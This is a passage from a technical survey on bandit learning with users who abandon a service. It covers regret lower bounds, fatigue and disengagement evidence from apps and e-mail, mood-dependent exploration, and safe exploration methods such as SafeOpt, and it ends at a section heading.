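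For example, suppose half of all users have thresholds below 0.5, users forgive four crossings, and the search only has to determine whether a threshold is above or below 0.5. Each pass tries 0, 0.5 and 1. If the user doesn't answer during a pass, a low-threshold user suffers two crossings, at 0.5 and at 1, while a high-threshold user suffers only the one at 1. The learner therefore gets two attempts at an answer to 0.5 from a low-threshold user before their patience runs out, and four from a high-threshold user. If both groups answer 40% of the time, 1 − 0.6² = 64% of low-threshold users complete the search and stay, compared with 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of high-threshold users.

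| Answers after acceptance | Answers after a crossing | Stay, threshold below 0.5 | Stay, threshold above 0.5 | Estimated share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 42% |
| 10% | 40% | 64% | 34% | 65% |

The true share is 50% in both rows. In the first row, the learner overestimates how much its users will tolerate, so it will be too bold and lose more of them. In the second, users rarely answer when they are content, so the learner struggles to identify the tolerant ones before their patience runs out and is too cautious. A larger exploration group wouldn't help in either case, because the estimate would still converge on the wrong number.

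If a share q of explorers leave, the distribution among those who stay differs from F by at most q at any point. The learner can observe q, so it can bound the resulting bias. With 10,000 explorers, the random error is around 1%, and q would have to be about that small to ensure that the bias is negligible. Very patient users might meet this condition, but Rangi and colleagues' theorems only require the budget to cover roughly the average number of crossings in a search, which allows many users to leave.

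The learner could also correct the sample, although UCB-PVI doesn't do this. Because the learner chooses the actions, it could calculate each type of user's chance of staying if it knew p₁ and p₂, and then give more weight to the types that often leave. In the first row, dividing 42 by 0.64 and 58 by 0.87 gives two nearly equal numbers, which restores the even split. But the learner would have to estimate p₁ and p₂ as well, and UCB-PVI estimates these from the same users who stayed.

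Hard feedback avoids the problem because every pass includes exactly one refusal, whatever the user's threshold. If the budget covers every pass, nobody leaves and all m explorers count towards the estimate. If it doesn't, they all run out of patience in the same pass, and the learner gets no sample rather than a biased one.

Offering an action that the user has already refused has an unexpected advantage: it helps avoid a biased sample. A learner that skipped those repeats to save patience would get no refusals from a user with a threshold of 0.99, but one in every pass from a user with a threshold of 0.01. If patience then ran short, the least tolerant users would leave first, which would bias the sample even with hard feedback.

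All of this assumes that every user has the same patience budget. If tolerance and patience are correlated, the users who stay may be unrepresentative, no matter how clearly everyone answers. For example, an estimate based only on the customers who remained in Southern California Edison's scheme would have missed some of its highest performers.

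## Lower bounds on regret and what they assume

Ignoring logarithms, the regret of Schmit and Johari's algorithm grows like √N, and that of UCB-PVI like N^(2/3). Finding out whether another algorithm could beat these rates requires a lower bound.

A lower bound on regret applies to every algorithm, so it has to cover a set of threshold distributions. For any single distribution, some algorithm will do well by luck. In the running example, a learner that plays 0.5 with everyone and ignores their answers has zero regret, but it would do badly if most users had thresholds below 0.4. A lower bound of order √N therefore means that for every algorithm and every large N, at least one distribution in a stated set gives regret of at least a constant times √N. If the set contains only well-behaved distributions, the learner has less to rule out, and the lower bound may be smaller.

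Kleinberg and Leighton found two rates at which regret grows for a seller whose buyers vary in what they will pay. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' account of these results, no algorithm can keep regret below order √N, where N is the number of buyers. The seller can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the expected reward r(x)(1 − F(x)) has a single highest point and curves smoothly downwards around it. Without these assumptions, the lower bound rises to order N^(2/3). With a thousand times as many buyers, √N is about 32 times as large and N^(2/3) is 100 times as large.

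### One smooth peak

A small example, not taken from any of the papers, shows where √N comes from. Suppose the learner knows that its users all come from one of two populations. In the first, thresholds are uniform, so a share 1 − x accepts x. In the second, the share that accepts x is 0.5 − 0.9(x − 0.5) for x near the middle of the scale. Half the users accept 0.5 in both populations, but the best action is 0.5 in the first and about 0.528 in the second.

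If the learner plays 0.5 with everyone, it can never find out which population it has. If it plays 0.6, which 40% accept in the first population and 41% in the second, it needs on the order of 10,000 users to tell them apart. In the first population, each of those users adds 0.01 to its regret, for a total of about 100. If it plays 0.7 instead, the shares are 30% and 32%, so it needs about a quarter as many users, but each adds 0.04, and the total is again about 100.

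If the slopes of the two populations differ by h instead of 0.1, telling them apart adds about 1/h² of regret. A learner that doesn't try to tell them apart and plays the wrong peak loses about h²/16 per user, or Nh²/16 over N users. Regret is small when h is large, because the difference is easy to detect, and when h is tiny, because playing the wrong peak loses little. The worst case lies in between, at h = 2/N^(1/4), where the two amounts of regret are equal. Each is then √N/4, which is 250 for a million users.

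This problem also arises when there are only a few possible thresholds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a √N lower bound for buyers with at most three different valuations, even when charging the best valuation earns clearly more than charging the second best. A seller who charges 0.5 can't tell whether a small group of buyers would buy at a very slightly lower price without trying that price. They also prove that with K valuations, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KN), provided that N is at least K³. When K is N^(1/3), the largest value this condition allows, the bound is of order N^(2/3).

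### A plateau with a hidden bump

*Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows how the higher rate arises even with fairly ordinary thresholds. The paper uses "threshold" for the learner's action and "latent value" for the hidden limit. The learner gets one answer from each person.

In Zhang and colleagues' construction, the reward equals the action, as in the running example. For x between 1/3 and 1/2, a share 1/(4x) of users accepts x, so the expected reward is exactly 1/4. It is lower everywhere else. They then move some users' thresholds from just below a point w to just above it. This creates a small bump in the expected reward around w and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. F stays Lipschitz because the change adds or removes only a limited share of users per unit of the scale.

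The bump is 6ε wide and 3wε high. With ε = 0.002, it can sit in 13 non-overlapping places. At its centre, the share of users who accept the action is 0.6 percentage points higher than it would be without the bump, so checking one place reliably takes around 100,000 users. Checking one place gives no information about the other twelve, so a million users are too few to check them all. A learner that misses the bump loses between 2,000 and 3,000 in total.

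In general, the bump could be in about 1/ε places, and checking each takes about 1/ε² users, so checking them all takes about 1/ε³. With N users, the learner can't reliably find a bump whose ε is much below N^(−1/3). Missing a bump of that size adds Nε to the regret, which is N^(2/3).

With a single smooth peak, distant actions are clearly worse, so the learner soon knows roughly where to look. It can't narrow the search this way on the plateau.

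Zhang and colleagues also prove that N^(2/3) is the best achievable rate in their setting. Their algorithm achieves this rate even if an adversary changes the threshold distribution and the reward function every round, and their lower bound holds even when both are fixed. Without the Lipschitz conditions, the reward can jump and many users can share exactly the same threshold. The bump can then shrink to a single point, and no finite number of answers guarantees an expected reward within 1/8 of the best.

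### Learning more from each user

So far, the learner has had only one answer per user. Schmit and Johari state the √N lower bound for algorithms that play the same action for a user's whole stay. They leave open whether the bound also holds for a learner that varies its actions, which can learn more about each user's threshold.

With discounting, it doesn't hold for a single smooth peak. The following argument for this is not in their paper. Suppose users leave at the first crossing and the learner knows the reward function. The learner plays one action for a long time, then raises it in tiny steps until the user leaves, which reveals the threshold. In Schmit and Johari's per-round units, with γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 132 rounds add up to less than a millionth per user. Over a million users, the climb therefore reduces total reward by less than 1.

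In the example with two populations, the learner can now play 0.5 with everyone. By climbing late, it learns how many of those who accepted 0.5 would also have accepted 0.6 or 0.7, so it can tell the populations apart without playing a worse action in the early rounds. On the plateau, the learner can start every user at 1/3. The climb then tests all 13 places on the same users, so the learner needs little more than 100,000 users instead of 1.3 million.

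The same idea gives a general algorithm. The learner keeps a list of actions that could still be the best and starts each new user on the lowest of them. A user who refuses that action would have refused the others too, and one who accepts it reveals their threshold later. Either way, the learner finds out how the user would have responded to every action on the list.

After t users, the algorithm has estimated the expected reward of each listed action to within about 1/√t, and it drops any action that is clearly worse than another. The next user then adds about 1/√t to the regret. Summing 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … over N users gives about 2√N. So the regret is at most of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, even for a plateau with a bump.

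A single smooth peak allows a still lower rate if F is Lipschitz:

- To compare two actions a distance d apart, the learner mainly has to estimate the share of users whose thresholds lie between them. That share is at most of order d, so the error after t users is only about √(d/t).
- An action at distance d from the peak earns about d² less than the best one. The learner can rule it out once d² exceeds √(d/t), which happens when d exceeds t^(−1/3).
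- The remaining actions lose at most about t^(−2/3) per user. Over N users, this adds up to order N^(1/3), or about 100 for a million users, before constants and logarithms.

The √N lower bound still holds for other distributions. Suppose the expected reward has two separate peaks whose heights differ by 1/√N. Even if the learner saw every user's exact threshold, N users would be too few to tell reliably which peak is higher, and choosing the wrong one for all N users gives a regret of √N.

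| Learner, with users who leave at the first crossing | Single smooth peak | Lipschitz only |
|---|---|---|
| Plays one action per user | √N | N^(2/3) |
| Climbs in late rounds | N^(1/3) or less | √N |

These rates leave out logarithms, and the second row comes from the argument above.

The late climb is hardly practical advice, because it eventually drives away every user, including those who had been content for 132 rounds. If a round is a week, the publisher would be driving away readers it had kept for two and a half years. This lowers the total reward in the model by almost nothing, but only because discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless. Schmit and Johari suggest studying average reward over a finite period instead. Late rounds would then count as much as early ones, and the climb would meaningfully lower the reward.

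### A lower bound for δ-regret

Rangi and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can beat UCB-PVI's regret rate of N^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their Theorem 5 is meant to show this. For any patience budget and any δ below 1, it gives a lower bound of order L^(1/3)N^(2/3), where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of r and F.

The proof begins with users who leave at the first crossing, for whom the δ-policy plays the best constant action. It shows that the expected reward r(x)(1 − F(x)) is Lipschitz with constant L, then applies a lower bound from *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011). The bound applies to a learner that repeatedly chooses an action from a continuous range and receives a noisy reward, with no information about the expected reward except that it is Lipschitz with constant L. The learner's worst-case regret after N rounds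 is at least 0.15 · L^(1/3)N^(2/3), or about 1,900 for L = 2 and a million rounds.

There is a small gap here. Bubeck and colleagues allow any Lipschitz payoff function, and their worst cases needn't be a rising reward multiplied by a falling chance of acceptance. Zhang and colleagues' later construction does have this form, so it can fill the gap for a learner with one answer per user. (It also meets the condition that every interval contains some users, as long as the bump isn't too close to 1/2.)

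A more serious problem is that Rangi and colleagues treat each user as one round of Bubeck and colleagues' problem, in which the learner gets one independent payoff per round. In Rangi and colleagues' model, however, the learner can change its action while the user is still there, as UCB-PVI does. The learner that climbs in late rounds has regret of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, which is below N^(2/3) for large N. The theorem as stated is therefore false for users who leave at the first crossing, at least with hard feedback. It could hold only for algorithms that play a single action per user.

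For more patient users, the proof splits the δ-regret into two parts:

1. what the δ-policy earns, minus what the best constant action would earn from users who leave at the first crossing;
2. what that constant action would earn, minus what the learner earns.

It treats the first part as never negative and applies the bound for impatient users to the second. But a learner can earn more from patient users, which can make the second part negative. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and one forgiven crossing, the best constant action earns 2.50 per user and the best adaptive policy earns 3.77. If δ is small and a learner falls short of that policy by 0.01, the first part is 1.27 and the second is −1.26. Their sum is 0.01 per user, and the bound for impatient users does not limit how small that sum can get.

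The first part can be negative too. With δ = 0.7 and one forgiven crossing, the δ-policy in the running example starts with 0.38. If the user accepts, it settles there, and if not, it settles at 0. It therefore earns only what a constant action of 0.38 would, about 2.36 per user instead of 2.50. (The inequality printed in the proof compares the δ-policy's total over all rounds with the constant action's reward in one round. The next step needs the constant action's total over all rounds.)

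The proof therefore gives no lower bound for patient users. The true rate could still be N^(2/3), but showing this would need a different proof. Late climbs are also possible with these users if they haven't left during the search, so a lower rate seems quite possible.

### Regret against the true optimum

Even if UCB-PVI's δ-regret grows like N^(2/3), its regret against the true optimum may grow faster. A bound on that regret must also include N times the δ-policy's own loss per user. By Rangi and colleagues' formula, this loss is at most 0.02 per user for the values in their simulation and B = 2. The added term is then 20,000 for a million users and 20 million for a billion, compared with 1 million for N^(2/3) at a billion users, before constants. With a fixed δ, the bound on regret against the true optimum therefore grows in proportion to N.

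The learner can avoid linear growth by choosing a smaller δ when it has more users. The paper does not state how much this helps, but we can calculate it from the published bounds. The calculation covers only hard feedback, because the proof for soft feedback has the problems described earlier.

With m explorers, exploration costs about m. Errors in the estimate of F cost the remaining users about N/(δ√m), because the learner has to divide by the share of users in an interval of width δ. These two costs are equal when m = (N/δ)^(2/3), which is also their order. If the δ-policy loses about δ² per user, the total regret is of order

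(N/δ)^(2/3) + Nδ².

A smaller δ raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when δ = N^(−1/8), which gives regret of order N^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. To reach this rate, the learner needs about N^(3/4) explorers. With the N^(2/3) explorers in Rangi and colleagues' theorem, the best rate from the same bounds is N^(7/9), at δ = N^(−1/9).

The δ² in this calculation comes from the paper's unproved formula. The weaker bound, of order δ, gives a slower rate:

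| Loss of the δ-policy per user | Best δ | Order of regret | δ for a million users | Regret for a million users, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order δ² (stated without proof) | N^(−1/8) | N^(3/4) | 0.18 | 32,000 |
| Order δ (proved) | N^(−1/5) | N^(4/5) | 0.06 | 63,000 |

For practical numbers of users, the second row is probably the better guide, because the first applies only when δ is small compared with 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, N^(−1/8) doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are about 26 billion users.

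If the patience budget is fixed at 2 or more, the learner needs more steps in each pass of the search as N grows. This doesn't change the rate in N, because discounting limits how much regret any one explorer can add.

### How patience affects regret

These results don't establish how regret depends on the patience budget B. Rangi and colleagues' upper bound for soft feedback grows like B^(2/3), while their lower bound doesn't contain B. They say the lower bound may not be tight in B, and they conjecture that the true lower bound depends on B because total reward rose with patience in their simulations. But the benchmark also earns more from patient users, so a higher total reward doesn't show whether regret grew or shrank.

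For a given number of users, regret can't keep growing like B^(2/3), because discounting limits the total reward from each user. In the running example, the best policy earns 4.08 from a user who forgives three crossings and 4.10 from one who never leaves, so patience beyond a few crossings adds very little reward that the learner could lose. More patience might even reduce regret, since a user who tolerates more crossings can give the learner more feedback before leaving.

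## When the risk of leaving depends on recent experience

In the basic threshold model, a user's past answers give the learner information about the threshold but never change it. Real users may grow tired, or forgive a useless alert because the last few were good. If so, the learner should also consider when to experiment, because the same mistake can do more harm at one moment than at another.

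### Evidence from apps and e-mail

In *Mobile apps in retail*, Wohllebe, Hübner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 17,500 users of a German retailer's app to five groups of 3,500 and varied how often each group got a promotional message over seven weeks. All groups also received one message at the start and one at the end.

| Messages in between | Users lost | Share lost | Opened the final message |
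|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| One a month | 89 | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| One every two weeks | 111 | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| One a week | 178 | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| Two a week | 226 | 6.5% | 10.9% |

The study counts everyone who could no longer receive the final message as having uninstalled the app, so the losses may include some people who only turned off notifications.

A fixed threshold could explain the losses. Compared with sending no messages, an extra 130 users left when sent one a week, and an extra 178 left when sent two. If annoyance built up with every message, doubling the messages might be expected to more than double the losses. The smaller increase suggests that one message a week was already enough to drive away the least tolerant users.

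The last column is harder to explain that way. Users who stayed opened the final message less often the more messages they had already received. The users who left were presumably less interested than average, so their leaving should have raised the open rate. Earlier messages seem to have changed how people responded to later ones.

This kind of change can be slow. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their usage fell at first, gradually recovered, and ended up higher than it would have been with more notifications. The account doesn't give the size of the effect. If it is right, a learner that judged the change by the first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Meta (2022) also reports that Instagram cut its notifications substantially without reducing engagement, by choosing those that would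 most affect what a user did.

Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, looked at relevance instead of volume. An airline had e-mailed the same seven sets of travel offers to 130,510 members of its loyalty programme over a year. The researchers used clicks on the first five sets to estimate how relevant the sixth and seventh would be to each customer. Customers for whom the sixth set was irrelevant were less likely to click on the seventh, even after allowing for the seventh set's own relevance.

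One extra point of relevance in the sixth campaign raises the odds of a later click by only about 6%. Oddly, that is three times the estimated effect of the seventh campaign's own relevance. Perhaps the relevance score partly measures a customer's general tendency to click. Bastani and colleagues call the result suggestive, since the data are observational, and a customer who doesn't click hasn't necessarily left.

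Some field studies offer evidence that past treatment matters, but they don't test when a learner should experiment. The support for the algorithms below comes from theory and simulation.

### Exploring after a good experience

Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, model a setting like a short-video app. In each round, the app picks one kind of video from a fixed list, and the user either likes the video or doesn't. Each kind has its own unknown chance of being liked. Each like gives a reward of 1, and the goal is to get the highest total reward per visit. Leaving is only temporary in this model, because the user later returns for another visit.

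The user remembers only whether they liked the previous video. After each new video, the chance that they end the visit depends on whether they liked that video and the one before it. The chance is highest if they liked neither and lowest if they liked both.

If the app knew every success rate, it would always show the kind of video with the highest one. This differs from the threshold model, where a higher action earns more but also carries more risk. Here the most popular kind of video is also the one most likely to keep the user watching, so the only difficulty is finding it.

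The learner still has to try the other kinds, and Yang and colleagues let it do so only when the user is in a good mood. Their algorithm, ULCB (for "upper and lower confidence bounds"), gives each kind of video a score. After a success the score is

average success rate + √(log t / 2n),

where t counts all rounds so far and n counts the rounds in which the app showed that kind. (The version in their proofs has a further, smaller term in the square root.) The second term is the usual UCB bonus for uncertainty. After a failure, the algorithm subtracts the same amount instead of adding it, and so favours videos with a long, good record.

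Suppose the app has shown one kind 9,000 times with a success rate of 0.9, and another 200 times with a success rate of 0.8:

| | Shown 9,000 times | Shown 200 times | App shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after a success | 0.92 | 0.95 | the less familiar kind |
| Score after a failure | 0.88 | 0.65 | the familiar kind |

The app learns from every round, so what it learns while the user is happy also improves its choices when the user is unhappy.

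### What a poor choice costs

In the paper's simplest example, a user ends the visit after two failures in a row and never otherwise. Let the best kind of video succeed 90% of the time and a poorer kind 80%. If the app always shows the best kind, it can expect 99 more likes when the last video succeeded and 90 when the last one failed. (These totals and the arithmetic below are worked out from the model and are not printed in the paper.)

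If the app shows the poorer kind once and the best kind from then on, the chance of failure in that round rises by 0.1.

- If the previous video succeeded, a failure loses one like now and lowers the expected future total from 99 to 90. That is a loss of 10, and 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- If the previous video failed, a failure loses one like now and ends the visit, so all 99 future likes are gone too. That is a loss of 100, and 0.1 × 100 = 10.

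The same poor choice therefore loses ten times as much after a bad experience as after a good one. In general, if μ is the best success rate and Δ is the gap between the two kinds, the loss is Δ/(1 − μ)² after a bad experience and Δ/(1 − μ) after a good one. The ratio is 1/(1 − μ), so it would be only 2 if the best video succeeded half the time. Timing matters most when the app is already good, because a visit that ends early would otherwise have lasted a long time.

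This doesn't mean that the algorithm reduces regret tenfold, because Yang and colleagues compare its bound with one for ordinary UCB that assumes every mistake adds the higher amount of regret. But with the best video, only about one round in eleven follows a failure. If UCB spread its experiments evenly over all rounds, the average mistake would add about 1.8 to regret, not 10. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a failure lowers the favourite's average, which can prompt UCB to switch to another video.

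### How fast the regret grows

Yang and colleagues prove that the regret grows only like log N, where N is now the number of visits. Their proof adds up the regret from poor choices separately for each mood. After failures, the total stays below a constant, however many visits there are, because the cautious score soon picks the best video almost every time. After successes, the number of poor choices grows like log N, as in an ordinary bandit problem, but each one adds less regret than a poor choice after failures.

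A refined version, KL-ULCB, uses tighter confidence bounds. In the example, its regret eventually grows like 22.5 · log N, while the bound for ULCB is 50 · log N. Each doubling of the number of visits then adds about 16 lost likes, compared with the 99 likes the best policy expects from a single visit. Yang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the long run no algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind can improve on KL-ULCB's rate or constant.

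The log N result holds the list of videos and their success rates fixed, while the √N lower bounds for thresholds describe a worst case that gets harder as the number of users grows, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If the poorer video succeeded 89% of the time instead of 80%, the constant for KL-ULCB would rise from 22.5 to about 185, because the two kinds of video would be much harder to tell apart.

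In simulations of 20,000 visits with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, both algorithms had lower regret than their ordinary counterparts, UCB and KL-UCB. They did far better than Q-learning, a general-purpose method that doesn't use the structure of the problem.

### When to explore after a bad experience instead

The result requires a clear best video and some chance that users stay after a success. Less obviously, it also requires that a poor choice do at least as much harm after a bad experience as after a good one.

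A poor choice can do less harm after a failure than after a success. Suppose a user leaves with probability 0.1 after two successful videos in a row and with probability 0.3 after any other pair. Once a video has failed, the chance of leaving after the next one is 0.3 whether it succeeds or not. But if the last video succeeded, a failure on the next one triples the chance of leaving, from 0.1 to 0.3.

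More precisely, an earlier failure raises the chance of leaving by some amount a if the new video fails too, and by some amount b if the new video succeeds. Let V(0) and V(1) be the expected future likes after a failure and after a success. The extra cost of a poor choice after a bad experience is then

Δ · (a · V(0) − b · V(1)).

For the user just described, a is 0 and b is 0.2, so the extra cost is negative. Exploring when users are in a good mood is right if a success mostly makes them forget what came before and a second failure reminds them of it.

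If the sign is negative, a modified algorithm explores after failures and plays safe after successes, with the same guarantees. To choose between the two versions, the designer must know how people react to pairs of experiences, and could estimate this from an app's records of when visits end.

An extension replaces the memory of one video with the user's mood, a moving average of all results in the visit, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the algorithm divides this scale into bins and explores only when the mood is in the top one. With many bins, its guarantee is nearly as good as possible, but it learns slowly because the mood is rarely in the top bin. Another version multiplies the bonus by 2s − 1, where s is the mood, so the algorithm shifts gradually from full caution at 0 to full exploration at 1. This version explores more in the early visits, but the regret bounds cover only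 the version with bins.

### Keeping most customers instead of all

Users in Yang and colleagues' model come back after every visit, but customers in Bastani and colleagues' model may leave permanently. A platform recommends products to a new customer whose tastes it doesn't know. The customer tolerates any product above some minimum appeal, and after each recommendation below that minimum, the customer leaves with a fixed probability. This is similar to the stay-probability model, except that the learner has to discover a whole set of preferences instead of one number.

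They prove that no policy can keep every customer, since any first recommendation will put somebody off. For some product ranges, standard bandit algorithms eventually lose everyone, because they never stop exploring and each recommendation outside the set a customer tolerates may drive that customer away. Even a greedy algorithm, which always recommends what currently looks best, can fail this way, because noisy feedback keeps changing which product looks best.

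The proposed remedy is to limit the choice of products before the customer arrives. The platform uses data on existing customers to pick a set of similar products that many people find acceptable, then runs a standard bandit algorithm within that set. Customers with unusual tastes will probably leave. Playing 0.5 in the threshold model similarly loses everyone whose threshold is below 0.5.

In simulations with ten products and up to 100 rounds, the restricted algorithm kept customers about as long as the unrestricted one when a bad recommendation drove them away only 1% of the time. It kept them twice as long at 50% and about four times as long at 100%. Updating the set every few rounds worsened the results because the platform was reacting mostly to noise.

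Bastani and colleagues also looked for disengagement in film ratings from the MovieLens website. They treated the 15% of users with the fewest ratings as having left. These users gave films an average of 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for everyone else. They report that the difference is highly significant, but it is only about as large as one of their own standard errors. They may have treated ratings from the same person as independent when testing for significance.

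### When the past matters only as evidence

A user's history can be useful even if it doesn't affect the user. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that users belong to hidden types with different tastes. A user who clicks on an article always stays for another, while one who doesn't click may leave for good.

In their example, 40% of users are of type x and the rest of type y, and everyone leaves at the first article they don't click on:

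| | Type x clicks | Type y clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 50% | 28% |
| Sports | 40% | 39% |

Sports is the better choice for a new user. But type x users click on sports slightly more often, so a user who stays after several sports articles is a little more likely to be type x. The best policy therefore switches to economics after about six clicks.

A learner that always recommends one category cannot match this, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. In this example, though, it grows very slowly. By direct calculation, always showing sports loses fewer than 20 clicks per million users, out of about 650,000. For two types and two categories, Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm that compares whole policies instead of single categories. Its regret for N users is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

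Cao and Sun (2019), in *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue*, also leave out the user's memory, even though the title refers to fatigue. A marketer sends a sequence of different messages, and the user accepts one, skips to the next, or leaves. Each unwanted message carries the same risk of driving the user away, whether it is the first or the tenth.

The marketer should send a message only if its expected revenue exceeds the expected cost of losing the user. Suppose 5% of users accept a message worth 1, and 2% of those who don't accept it leave. If a lost user costs 2, the message earns 0.05 per user on average and loses 0.02 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.038, so the marketer should send it. If a lost user costs 5, the loss is 0.095 and the marketer should stop before sending it. The messages worth sending should be ordered by expected profit divided by the chance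 that the message ends the sequence, highest first. When the marketer must learn the acceptance rates and the risk of leaving, the regret is at most of order M√(N log N) for M messages and N users.

### Satisfaction that rises and falls

Kanoria, Lobel and Lu (2022), in *Managing Customer Churn via Service Mode Control*, go furthest in letting experience build up. A customer's satisfaction is a moving average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. The customer may leave at any moment, but only while satisfaction is below a certain minimum. The firm can observe all this, so it has nothing to learn. It chooses between a risky mode with variable rewards and a safe mode whose steady rewards are too low to keep satisfaction above the minimum forever.

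The best policy is usually to use the mode with the higher average reward, except when the customer's satisfaction is near the minimum. Just above the minimum, the firm may do better with the safe mode even if it earns less on average, because a run of bad luck could make the customer unhappy. Just below it, the firm should use the risky mode even if that earns less on average. In one example with a minimum of 10, the risky mode averages 9 and the safe mode gives 8, but the firm uses the safe mode whenever satisfaction is between 10 and 22.1. In many of the calculations for a customer who starts at the minimum, this policy at least doubles the customer's total value compared with always using the mode with the higher average reward.

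Yang and colleagues recommend caution with an unhappy user, while Kanoria and colleagues recommend risk, but they mean different things by risk. In the video example, taking a risk means showing a video that may well be worse than the familiar one, which has the best chance of cheering the user up. In the service example, the safe choice is certain to leave the customer unhappy, and only a lucky run can lift them back above the minimum.

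Both models assume that content users like more also earns the app more. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so an app may earn more from content that users like less. Satisfaction accumulates over time, and users who stop engaging can return, but they are less likely to return than they would have been to stay. Making it harder for users to return lowers the app's revenue, but it can make them use the app more, because the app then has more reason to keep them satisfied. For an app that learns from N successive users, regret is of order √N if the range of content is limited and each item's revenue is linear in its effect on satisfaction. With a wider range, regret is guaranteed to be of order √N only when measured against half of what the best policy would earn.

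## Safe reinforcement learning with constraints that must not be broken

In every model so far, crossing the threshold carries a penalty, which the learner accepts when the expected gain is large enough. That trade-off would be unacceptable for a Mars rover, so safe reinforcement learning often treats the limit as a constraint. The learner must stay on the safe side in every round, including while it is still learning, and no reward can make up for a crossing. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee usually holds only with high probability, for example a 95% chance of never crossing during the whole run.

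If thresholds are uniform, a learner that gets only yes-or-no answers would have to stay at 0.05 or below forever under such a rule, because any higher action has more than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. In the running example, it would earn at most 0.475 per user instead of 2.5.

Methods for safe exploration achieve more because the learner can measure how close it is to the limit and knows how quickly that measure can change from one action to the next.

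### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that much of the later work builds on. The learner chooses from a finite set of actions and gets a noisy measurement of an unknown function after each choice. It may only choose actions for which the function is at or above a required level. In the original version this function is the reward itself, while later versions use a separate measure of safety.

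Suppose a publisher can ask a reader how satisfied they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader's satisfaction at action x is 1 − x, and the reader leaves if it falls below 0.4, so the threshold θ is 0.6. The publisher knows the required level of 0.4 but not how satisfaction depends on x. It does know that sending nothing is safe, and that satisfaction changes by at most L = 2 times the change in x. The search then repeats four steps:

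1. The learner measures satisfaction at an action it has already certified as safe. This gives a lower and an upper bound that contain the true value with high probability.
2. It certifies new actions using the lower bound. If the lower bound at x, minus L times the distance from x to x′, is still at least 0.4, then x′ is safe even in the worst case.
3. It repeats the calculation with the upper bound. This shows which uncertified actions might still turn out to be safe, and which certified actions are therefore worth measuring again.
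4. Among the certified actions that could expand the safe set or could turn out to be the best, it next measures the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

So the learner visits only the cautious set, from the second step, and uses the optimistic set, from the third, to decide where to measure. Suppose it measures each action until the bounds are 0.02 apart, and the lower bound is always 0.02 below the truth, which is the worst case:

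| Action measured | True satisfaction | Lower bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.290 |
| 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.690 | 0.435 |
| 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.508 |
| 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.544 |
| 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.436 | 0.562 |

The learner takes shorter steps as it approaches the limit and never crosses it. A gradual climb was a poor plan in the basic threshold model, but it works here because each measurement shows how far the learner can safely go next.

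SafeOpt obtains its bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of every action and the uncertainty of each estimate. The uncertainty is smaller near actions already measured. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the assumptions behind these bounds. If the publisher wrongly believed that L was 0.5, the first measurement would certify every action up to 1 as safe, and the next one could drive the reader away. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors and walking robots, but notes that it isn't always clear how to set SafeOpt's parameters for a truly unknown function. A newer variant needs only an upper limit on L, but the user still has to supply that limit.

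Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while a standard algorithm without the safety constraint soon made one. Both tests used existing data and did not involve live users or patients.

### Where the expansion stops

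In the publisher's case, the certified range approaches 0.58 but does not pass it. At 0.58 the true satisfaction is 0.42 and the lower bound is 0.40, which leaves no margin for another step. More precise measurements would allow another step but take more time. In Sui and colleagues' bound, the number of measurements grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the width at which the learner stops measuring. Halving ε would move the endpoint from 0.58 to 0.59 but take about four times as many measurements.

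So a strip below the limit stays untested. Its width depends on how steeply satisfaction falls there. With an ε of 0.02, the strip is 0.02 wide if the slope is 1, and 0.2 wide if the slope is 0.1. The value of L affects only the number of steps, as long as L isn't too low and the available actions are close together.

The learner may also miss safe actions on the far side of an unsafe region, because it can't cross that region. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action that a learner could certify step by step from the starting point with measurements accurate to ε. SafeOpt comes within ε of this action's value with high probability. Like δ-regret, this comparison leaves out any actions beyond the point where a cautious learner stops.

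Some algorithms also stop expanding the safe set because its edge no longer looks promising. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) combines two rules for choosing measurements. The first keeps measuring near the edge until the safe set can't grow, then continues there until the uncertainty is very low. The second measures near the edge only while the best action might be there. Used alone, the second rule can stop the expansion too early and miss the best safe action.

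### When the learner has to travel

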